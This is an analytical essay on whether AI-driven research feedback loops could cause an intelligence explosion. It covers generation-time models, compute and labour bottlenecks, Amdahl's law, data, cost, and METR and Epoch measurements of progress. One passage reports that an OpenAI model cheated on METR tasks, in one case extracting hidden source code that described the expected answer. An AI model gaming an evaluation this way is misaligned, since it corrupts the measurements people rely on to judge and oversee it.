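If every generation takes at least a month, only a finite number can pass by any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite too, however large the improvements are. AI could become infinitely capable by a finite date only by completing infinitely many generations before then, which would require the generation time to fall towards zero quickly enough. If successive generations take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, all of them finish within two years. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, the generation time still approaches zero, but the total time grows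 without limit, so capability remains finite at every date.

Ord's Zeno condition, named after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over infinite series of steps, requires the generation times to have a finite sum. Ord proves that growth in such a model is singular if and only if the Zeno condition holds and capability increases without bound. If generation times shrink too slowly, growth won't be singular even if each generation multiplies capability by astronomically larger factors. But capability can reach infinity through small, fixed gains per generation if generation times shrink fast enough.

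An early example of singular growth comes from a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory. He imagined AI systems taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI systems then run twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on, so the entire infinite series of doublings takes four years. This requires the time per doubling to keep halving, but in practice a factory needs some minimum time to produce a new kind of chip.

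The same correction can be applied to the worked example above, where r = 1.2 and the first doubling takes 12 months. Suppose that each doubling is one generation and that no generation can take less than a month. The first 22 doublings go exactly as before, taking about 101 of the 110 months and making software about four million times as good as it was at the start. After that, software doubles once a month and never becomes infinitely good. An intelligence explosion could therefore be large enough to matter without being infinite. The more important unknown is how short a generation can become, which depends on how long training runs and experiments take.

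Ord's other main result concerns growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on. After a year it has grown about 310-fold. It keeps accelerating but is finite at every date, so its graph lacks the vertical asymptote that a singular curve approaches but never crosses.

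Economists' models usually exclude such growth. They make the speed of improvement proportional to some power of the current level, and in a continuous model of that kind, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called a singularity. (Ord calls this power r, but it equals 2 − 1/r in terms of the r used here.) If improvement comes in steps of fixed length, growth can be faster than exponential without a singularity. For example, if each generation adds the square of the current level, a system that starts at 2 goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806, then more than three million. A continuous version of the same rule would reach a singularity, but the stepped version never does. Ord concludes that when feedback takes time, we should normally expect accelerating growth without a singularity.

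A shrinking doubling time therefore doesn't show that progress is heading for a singularity. In the example that starts at 2, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays constant.

Ord thinks the feedback loops in AI research have very different minimum lengths. An AI system can revise the software around a model in seconds, but developing the next way of training models takes months, and replacing today's most advanced technique for printing chips could take decades. The fastest loops cover only a small part of the work, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower ones advance too. He finds it plausible that an explosion would have several phases: exponential growth at the pace of human research, acceleration while AI shortens the generations, much faster exponential growth once generations can't get any shorter, and finally a plateau.

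His analysis also implies that measuring r today cannot settle whether growth will be singular, because that depends on the entire future path, including how far the generation time can fall. An r above 1 is evidence for an explosion but doesn't confirm one, and an r below 1 doesn't rule one out. How fast progress appears to be also depends on the scale used. Chess programs have improved in a roughly straight line on the Elo scale, but that scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Ord suggests that AI companies should have to report their generation times, which would be easier to interpret.

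He adds that AI research could become dangerously fast without any of this. If automation made everything happen ten times as fast but the curve otherwise kept its shape, the world would have to absorb a decade of progress every year.

### How strong the loop was in September 2026

The two-equation model starts from full automation. To assess the present, when people still do much of the research, we need to know how much AI progress actually adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues built their model around this quantity. In it, algorithmic efficiency and training compute together determine AI capabilities, and those capabilities then help human researchers to raise algorithmic efficiency further. Acceleration in efficiency sustains itself if:

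(return to research) × (response of research effort to capabilities) × (response of capabilities to efficiency) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%. The return to research plays the same role as r. In the simple model, the other two factors multiply to 1 because doubling software doubles the research workforce. Cunningham and colleagues drop that assumption, so an r above 1 is not enough for an explosion if better AI adds only a little to research, and an r below 1 might be enough if better AI adds a great deal.

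They also show how a loop could be strong for a while and then weaken. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, overall efficiency would at most double, because the other process would need as much computing power as before. The result would be a "growth spurt" that ended unless AI learned to improve the other process too.

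Acceleration could also be narrow, with algorithms improving faster and faster while the skills that matter most to the economy advance at their old pace. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term. But a narrow system might discover something that broadens the acceleration, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

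In a more elaborate version of the model, better AI earns more revenue, which buys chips and data that improve AI further. In principle, this could sustain acceleration even if the software loop alone were too weak. But this version requires five more elasticities, and Cunningham and colleagues left estimating it for later work.

The basic version is what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments had all roughly tripled each year. To measure capabilities they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. Each doubling of training compute has gone with a rise of about 4.5 points, which corresponds to a value of 6.5 for the response of capabilities to efficiency. With these two values, the product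 exceeds 1 only if each ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured this directly, so Cunningham and colleagues used a longer comparison. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that they got about four times as much done with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. If that is right, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by a little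 less than half, but self-sustaining acceleration would require research effort to double. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback loops were "not currently strong enough" for this, but appeared to be getting stronger.

Even 9% may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and total research output rises by less than engineers' productivity because research also depends on computing power. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that would be only 2% to 4% per point, which would make the loop 3.5 to 7 times too weak, close to Naam's estimate of 5 to 10 times.

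The loop may nevertheless have crossed the threshold already. The 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from being of doubtful use to writing most of the code. If the gain per point had risen steadily from zero to 18%, the average would still be 9%, but the latest gain would be above the threshold. The return to research is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026) that algorithmic efficiency, counting every stage of development, rises tenfold a year. If research inputs had still only tripled, the return would be about 2 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, which is below 9%. But inputs have probably grown faster too, and more input for the same progress means a lower return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

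The calculation is more reliable for identifying which numbers matter than for determining which side of the threshold the companies are on. It also relies on evidence available as of 15 September 2026, before METR's November report. According to the Hyperdimensional post *Iron Makes Iron*, that report found that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate.

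## What could hold the feedback back

AI progress at a company could double in speed, as METR thinks it has at Anthropic, and still level off soon afterwards. Research needs several inputs, and if AI systems multiply only one, the scarcest of the others will limit progress. The usual candidates are computing power for experiments, the time that training takes, work that AI can't yet do, data, and money.

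### Computing power for experiments

Researchers test most new ideas by training small models and comparing the results. A company with more researchers but the same chips would have more ideas but no more computing power to test them. Experiments already took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, and the final training of models took the other 10%.

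How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace computing power. Economists have two standard ways to model this. The first is the Cobb-Douglas function:

output = labour^a × compute^(1 − a)

Because the weight a lies between 0 and 1, extra labour always raises output, but by less each time. With equal weights (a = 1/2), 100 times the labour and the same compute give 10 times the output.

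The second treats the two inputs as strict complements, so that the scarcer one determines the output:

output = the smaller of labour and compute

If a company's researchers already keep its chips fully busy, 100 times the labour would add almost nothing, just as a hundredth driver adds almost nothing to a taxi firm with one car. In an intermediate case, where output is the harmonic mean of labour and compute and the two start out equal, extra labour helps at first but can never quite double output.

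| Labour, with compute fixed | Cobb-Douglas, equal weights | Cobb-Douglas, labour's weight 1/3 | Harmonic mean | Strict complements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times the output | 2.2 times | 1.8 times | No gain |
| 100 times | 10 times | 4.6 times | 1.98 times | No gain |
| 10,000 times | 100 times | 22 times | Just under 2 times | No gain |

Putting a Cobb-Douglas function into the two-equation model makes acceleration harder to sustain. Doubling the AI workforce no longer doubles the research it does, so r has to exceed 1/a instead of 1, where a is labour's weight. The threshold is 2 if labour and compute have equal weights, and 3 if labour's weight is a third. Ho and Whitfill use a third in their main calculation because they guess that leading companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute, and in a competitive market an input's share of spending should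 match its weight. This adjustment puts all their central estimates of r below the threshold. With a harmonic mean or strict complements, no value of r would be high enough.

Some evidence from OpenAI is consistent with a shortage of compute. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam points out that the company's token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. OpenAI cautioned that compute availability may increasingly determine how fast experiments can run, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. But agents also spend tokens on writing and debugging code, and a count of experiments doesn't show whether researchers are choosing better ones.

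A survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If both cuts would reduce a team's output equally, a Cobb-Douglas function would give compute a weight of about 0.6, close to Ho and Whitfill's guess. These are opinions about fairly modest cuts, though, and may not hold for a hundredfold increase in labour.

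The main reply is that better software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. When a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, they can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Eth and Davidson's Forethought report cites a 44-fold fall between 2012 and 2019 in the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard. If similar gains let the same chips run more experiments as the AI workforce grows, the acceleration could continue even if labor and compute are strict complements.

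The reply depends on whether experiments with models of a fixed ability stay informative. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as their newest one, and each new model uses as many chips as the company can spare, efficiency gains won't let them run more experiments. Some important ideas, such as the transformer, show much larger gains at large scale.

### Experiments that could settle the compute question

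The historical data do not establish how well labour replaces compute, so Ho and Whitfill propose giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves the algorithms.

The budgets would have to differ a great deal. Doubling a team's labour at fixed compute should raise its output by 41% under an equal-weight Cobb-Douglas function and by 33% under a harmonic mean, and no realistic study could distinguish the two. With 100 times the labour, output should rise tenfold under Cobb-Douglas but less than twofold under a harmonic mean. No company can hire 100 times as many researchers for a trial, but cutting a team's compute to a hundredth produces the same ratio of labour to compute. Output should then fall to 10% of normal under Cobb-Douglas, 2% under a harmonic mean and 1% under strict complements. A company could also increase labour by giving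 a team many more AI agents while keeping its compute for experiments fixed.

Ho and Whitfill also suggest taking many improvements found in small training runs and testing each at several larger scales. If the gains usually persisted, companies could rely on small experiments, and a fixed stock of chips would constrain them less.

Only a few companies can afford to run this second kind of experiment at the scale of the newest models, where it matters most. A short trial of the first kind could make compute look more essential than it is, because human teams that suddenly lost most of their chips might do badly for a few months and then learn to work with less.

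### The time a training run takes

Some research has to happen in sequence, however many researchers and chips there are. The usual economic models leave this out. Ho and Whitfill note that in these models a large enough workforce could make unlimited progress almost immediately, whereas real researchers have to wait for one experiment to finish before they can design the next. The longest wait is for the main training run. Each run takes about three months, so a company can complete only four successive runs a year.

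Forethought replies that efficiency gains can shorten the training runs. When its algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can train an equally good model in half the time, a better model in the same time, or something in between. Suppose that efficiency doubles with each generation and the first run takes three months. If the developer uses every gain to make a better model, each run still takes three months. If it splits the gains evenly between better models and shorter runs, each run takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, and an infinite series of runs would take a little over ten months in total.

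Competition pushes developers towards better models instead of shorter training runs, although a company that wanted the fastest possible feedback might choose shorter runs. Preparing and testing a model also take time, so the time each generation takes can't shrink forever. Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such a minimum rules out infinite growth, but even steady three-month generations could bring enormous progress if each improved enough on the last.

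### Work that AI can't do

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit that unautomated work places on the whole. If a share h of the work stays at human speed and everything else becomes s times faster, then:

overall speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If people still have to do 10% of the work in a 100-day project, AI can speed up only the other 90 days. Doing that part ten times as fast cuts the project to 19 days, a speedup of 5.3. Doing it 100 times as fast cuts the project to 10.9 days, a speedup of 9.2. Even if AI did its part instantly, the 10 days of human work would remain, so the project could speed up at most tenfold.

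The limit rises quickly as the human share falls, to twentyfold at 5% and a hundredfold at 1%. Automating the last few tasks could therefore matter more than automating all the earlier ones, and years of modest gains could be followed by a sharp speed-up near the end. People can also change the work to suit automation, for example by reviewing one result in ten instead of all of them.

Some of the remaining tasks are unlike programming. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of undigitised scientific papers. But the article also warns that it is hard to guess which jobs are safe. Designing algorithms seemed safe until AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, began doing it.

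OpenAI's figures for October 2026 show that automation is still uneven. According to a Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 29% of those that involved building environments for training and evaluating models. Staff also said that the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come mostly from people. Researchers working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Those working on the first stage had developed some with the company's coding agent, and one said that it had suggested important ideas. Staff still thought they were better than AI at picking promising directions, but one was not at all sure that this would last.

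Researchers call this skill "research taste", meaning the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. It is especially valuable when chips are scarce. If one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement and better judgement raises that to one in five, the same chips yield four times as many improvements. Excellent taste could therefore partly make up for a shortage of compute. An AI workforce with poor taste would use its chips on useless experiments. Taste is hard to train because people may not learn for months whether a research direction was good.

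Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may help most in areas with little room left for improvement. They expect larger gains where results are easy to verify, such as in making models run more efficiently, than in designing new architectures. But if the low-level code that runs on the chips already reaches 50% of its maximum efficiency, even perfect automation can only double its efficiency.

### Data

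A better training method still needs data, and running more AI researchers doesn't increase the supply of useful human text or expert demonstrations. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by having models generate data and programs check it. They also build virtual environments in which a model practises a task and earns rewards. AlphaZero, another DeepMind system, mastered chess in four hours this way, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*.

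In fields where results can't be checked quickly, models still need far more examples than people do, and according to Transformer, fixing this will probably take a new approach to AI. People who expect an explosion reply that automated researchers would find one. This reply is somewhat circular, because it relies on the automated researchers making a conceptual breakthrough before the shortage of data holds them back.

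Patel answers more directly, predicting in a passage that Noahpinion quotes that automated engineers will build tens of thousands of times more training environments than companies have now. That would help a great deal if the environments were good, but building them is one of the tasks at which OpenAI's agents still usually failed in October.

Researchers don't know how much past software progress came from better data and how much from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the data they have, in which case data may never become the limit. Ho and Whitfill suggest experiments here too, with researchers controlling both the algorithm and the training data to measure what each contributes. Ho and Whitfill would think a software explosion less likely if most of the gains turned out to come from better data.

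A shortage of data would probably affect some abilities more than others. AI research produces code and measurable results that a company can use for training, so systems might keep improving at that work while falling behind in medicine or management. The feedback loop could then continue, but its benefits outside AI research would come more slowly.

### Money

AI research labour costs money to run, even if copying it costs little. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026 and that the heaviest tenth each used at least $23,000. Over 250 working days, these amounts come to $600,000 and nearly $6 million. They are list prices, so the company's own costs may be much lower. But chips that are running agents for its researchers can't also serve paying customers or train the next model.

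Garicano and Imas found that the cost of further progress has so far been rising. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, some critics raised the same issue after METR's November report, observing that Anthropic's gains seemed to come from spending on compute that was growing even faster. If they are right, much of the acceleration would end when the spending stopped rising. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Five more years at that rate would mean nearly 400 times as many chips, and they warn that electricity, capital or the size of the economy may prevent this.

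AI self-improvement may at some point stop being worthwhile, because developing and testing each successor could take more resources than its benefits justify. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a study in which scientists in China make this point.

The reply is that costs fall and revenue rises as AI improves. According to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, one price index fell from over $2 per million tokens in June 2026 to 99 cents by early September. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that individual companies already use revenue from better models to buy more chips. A software explosion wouldn't need new chips, so a company that could no longer afford them might still speed up if its existing ones were enough. Money is therefore a weaker objection to the software loop than compute is, although it could affect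 how many chips a company has when the loop begins.

### Naam's case against an imminent explosion

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction novelist, combined several of these limits in his September 2026 essay. He distinguishes five types of self-improvement. In the first, AI makes human researchers more productive. In the next three, it works with increasing autonomy but still faces diminishing returns. Returns accelerate into runaway superintelligence only in the fifth. Naam thinks the first two types already exist and expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point. He doubts this would lead to the fifth type without a major conceptual breakthrough.

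Part of his case is that AI does worse at real research than benchmarks suggest. The benchmark score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, converts to a time horizon of about four hours, meaning that it succeeds at tasks of that length 80% of the time. For the research tasks that OpenAI's staff gave their agents in July, he estimates a horizon of about 15 minutes. Autonomous research would require an AI system to complete many such tasks in a row. If it had an independent 80% chance of completing each 15-minute step, its chance of getting through an eight-hour day without a failure would be less than one in a thousand.

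Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. The calculation is also too harsh on agents that can notice a mistake and try again. But the gap has persisted. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam's follow-up from November, adds data from Google and finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the popular projections implied.

His other main argument is that improving AI faces diminishing returns at every step, so even full automation wouldn't guarantee an explosion. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, but he calls this tentative and says that forecasters, possibly including himself, have repeatedly underestimated AI. He also argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration yet, but METR's November report has put that in doubt.

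The 5-to-10 figure describes the loop while people still do much of the work, and Amdahl's law suggests that the figure could change quickly. When the human share falls from 50% to 25%, the maximum speedup rises from 2 to 4, and when it falls from 10% to 5%, the maximum rises from 10 to 20. Each further step towards automation could therefore speed up research more than the last, until a shortage of compute or something else became the limit. Naam gives good reasons to doubt that the loop sustained itself in September 2026, but his estimate is much less informative about what would follow full automation.

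### Whether a million agents would help

Premise 2 of the argument for an explosion is that there would be millions of AI researchers. In his October follow-up, Naam considers how much each one would add. He argues that running more agents in parallel mostly makes work faster and does less to help them solve harder problems. The number of agents needed to double output depends on how steeply returns diminish. If output grows as the number of agents raised to the power 0.5, doubling it takes four times as many agents. At a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. With logarithmic returns, every tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount of output. In Naam's reading, the clearest experiments with larger teams show logarithmic gains or worse.

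Logarithmic returns would be too weak to sustain an explosion. Going from one researcher to a million takes about 20 doublings, so one more doubling would add only about a twentieth to the workforce's output. If each doubling of software efficiency took 20% more research than the one before, progress would slow from the start. People who expect an explosion assume much higher returns. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Naam calculates that Chan and colleagues assume even higher returns, with a doubling of research labour making software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

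OpenAI used a swarm of about 10,000 agents to produce its claimed solution to a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. That total of about 880,000 agent-hours measures effort, and doesn't show whether 1,000 agents would have solved the problem in a few weeks or never. The result is therefore weaker evidence for the optimists than it seems.

Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* is more hopeful, up to a point. Splitting a task among many agents can get much more done in a given time and avoids the limit on how much text one model can consider at once, although swarms may be prone to groupthink. Noam Brown, who works on these systems at OpenAI, said that the company now trains some models alongside other agents and lets them message one another, and that this was very difficult to get right. Experiments with agents without this training may therefore understate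 what later swarms can do.

The two sides may also have different kinds of research in mind. Naam accepts that returns can be linear when jobs are independent, and much AI research consists of independent jobs, such as speeding up hundreds of pieces of code or cleaning thousands of data sets. A million agents could help a lot with that work but add little to the search for a successor to the transformer, because most of them might work on the same few ideas.

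## What public measures of AI progress show

Outsiders can't see how much of a company's research its AI systems do, but they can test the models it releases. If AI were already speeding up its own development, one would expect new models to improve at a rising rate. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index are the two public measures that go back far enough to check this.

### How METR measures time horizons

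*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The suite METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It estimates the times for tasks that have no usable human data.

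Each model then attempts every task several times, and a program scores the attempts. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to each model's results, which is equivalent to:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β measures how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success, so h is the 50% time horizon. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a tenth of the 50% horizon if β is 0.6. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is close to this ratio, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over 1 hour.

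A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, not to how long a model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The human times are for someone new to the project, and an experienced employee would often need less. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a particular task at the horizon may not have an even chance of success. On tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

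### How the choice of window changes the trend

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with its enlarged suite. These are some of the results:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
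| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 11 hours 59 minutes. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. METR warned that its tasks give unreliable results above that length.

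How fast the horizon has grown depends on where one starts counting. In METR's January data, the trend looks like this:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

After the March correction, METR's fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of about 129 days, or a little over four months, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. People now usually quote this figure.

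All three rows can be right, because an average that includes slow early years hides a later speed-up. But a later start leaves fewer models to fit, and METR gives no uncertainty range for the 89-day figure. Doubling times vary even more over shorter periods. The horizon doubled in about 50 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3. The doubling time was then 137 days between o3 and GPT-5, and 188 days between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. Taken alone, those nine months of 2025 suggest that progress was slowing sharply, but Opus 4.6 then more than doubled the horizon in under three months.

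Some of the apparent speed-up may come from the tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A trend that starts in 2024, when GPT-4o's horizon was about five minutes, includes most of this easy stretch, so the 89-day doubling time probably exaggerates the pace. The easy stretch can't explain all of the speed-up, because the doubling time still averaged about 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, when the best horizons were all above 30 minutes. That is much shorter than the long-run doubling time of 196 days.

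Some forecasters expect the doubling time to keep shrinking. METR found that an ordinary exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models with human reliability instead of a fixed 50% success rate. It finds better support for faster-than-exponential growth on that measure than on METR's, where there is little so far.

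A system that completed at least half of all tasks, however long they were, would have an infinite time horizon by definition, but it might be no better than a good human professional. For this reason, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors, in a post for METR (2026), finds it plausible that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially. Such growth would be weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion than the shape of the curve suggests.

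### Weaknesses in the measurements

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people on unrealistic tasks. This makes it much harder to tell what a 12-hour horizon means in an office, but it matters less for the trend. If METR's estimates of how long people take were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time wouldn't change.

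An error that grows with task length is more worrying. Only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. The economist Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a systematic mistake in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. If METR overestimated the long tasks, and Opus 4.5's true horizon was therefore 160 minutes instead of 320, the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be 193 days instead of 113, and the acceleration would disappear.

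A reanalysis from late November makes such a large error seem less likely. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and for people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time.

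The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. *How to game the METR plot* points out that some 2025 estimates depended heavily on just 14 tasks lasting one to four hours. METR found that Opus 4.6's horizon falls from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when publicly available tasks are excluded. More successes can also lower the estimate. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have fallen to 9 hours, because its occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve and stretch it toward longer tasks.

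Results also depend on how METR treats cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives the model a horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours, and leaving out those attempts gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400). METR (2026) does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

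Other kinds of work have very different horizons. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which also covers self-driving, found similarly exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels.

METR replaced part of this ageing suite on 20 November 2026. The new suite includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically.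 METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. This suggests that results on coding tasks overstate how close AI is to doing a researcher's whole job.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models usually get close to the maximum score on a benchmark within one to three years, as Epoch AI notes, so no single test can track progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, using a statistical model like those examiners use to compare pupils who took different exams. An AI model scores high if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. Epoch AI estimates capability and difficulty together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test.

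Epoch AI sets the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4 scores 125.8, but its position is very uncertain, with an interval of about 115 to 133.

Epoch AI looked for acceleration in the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It compared one straight line through the scores with two lines that meet at a break. The best-fitting break was in April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a speed-up of about 90%. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the break could have come anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. A similar analysis of METR's horizons found a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

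The likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through a problem before answering. The first, OpenAI's o1-preview, appeared in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. But Epoch AI required its two lines to meet, so a sudden jump in scores could have moved the estimated date earlier.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allows for such a jump. It fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tests how well each predicts scores left out of the fit, up to six months ahead. For the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best description was one line for older models and a separate line for reasoning models, which starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend steadily upwards did nearly as well, so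 the data can't rule out continuous acceleration. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

This acceleration was real in coding and mathematics, but it is poor evidence for the feedback loop, because people developed the new training method when it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the gains will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' computing power. Until then, a company can expand that kind of training much faster than its total stock of chips. If this is right, the speed-up came partly from a one-time increase in the share of computing power used for reinforcement learning.

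Growth in the index had not clearly slowed by September 2026. At that point, Epoch AI estimated the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, scored 167, 17 points more than GPT-5 had thirteen months earlier. That is about 16 points a year, almost the same as the rate Epoch AI had found for 2024 and 2025.

### What a straight line on the index means

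A point at the top of such a scale may not represent the same gain in capability as a point at the bottom. The essay *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The statistical model determines the spacing between scores. In models of this type, adding a fixed number of points multiplies a system's odds of success on a given question by a fixed amount, so a straight line represents exponential growth in the odds, as on the Elo scale in chess.

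A steady rise in the ECI also corresponds to exponential growth in other measures. Cunningham and colleagues used a figure of 4.5 ECI points per doubling of training compute. At that rate, the ECI's rise before April 2024 was equivalent to effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, and its later rise to about 11-fold. Time horizons have also grown roughly exponentially while the ECI rose steadily, so a straight line on the ECI represents fast progress without acceleration.

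Steady gains in the odds of success can still produce sudden changes in what a model is useful for. If a project has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model with a 45% chance of success at each step will practically never finish it. Multiplying the model's odds by 11 raises its chance per step to 90%, but it still finishes only 12% of such projects. Multiplying them by 11 again raises the chance per step to 99%, and the model finishes 82%. The two improvements are the same size on the index, but a user might see only the second as a major advance.

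### How quickly models exhaust benchmarks

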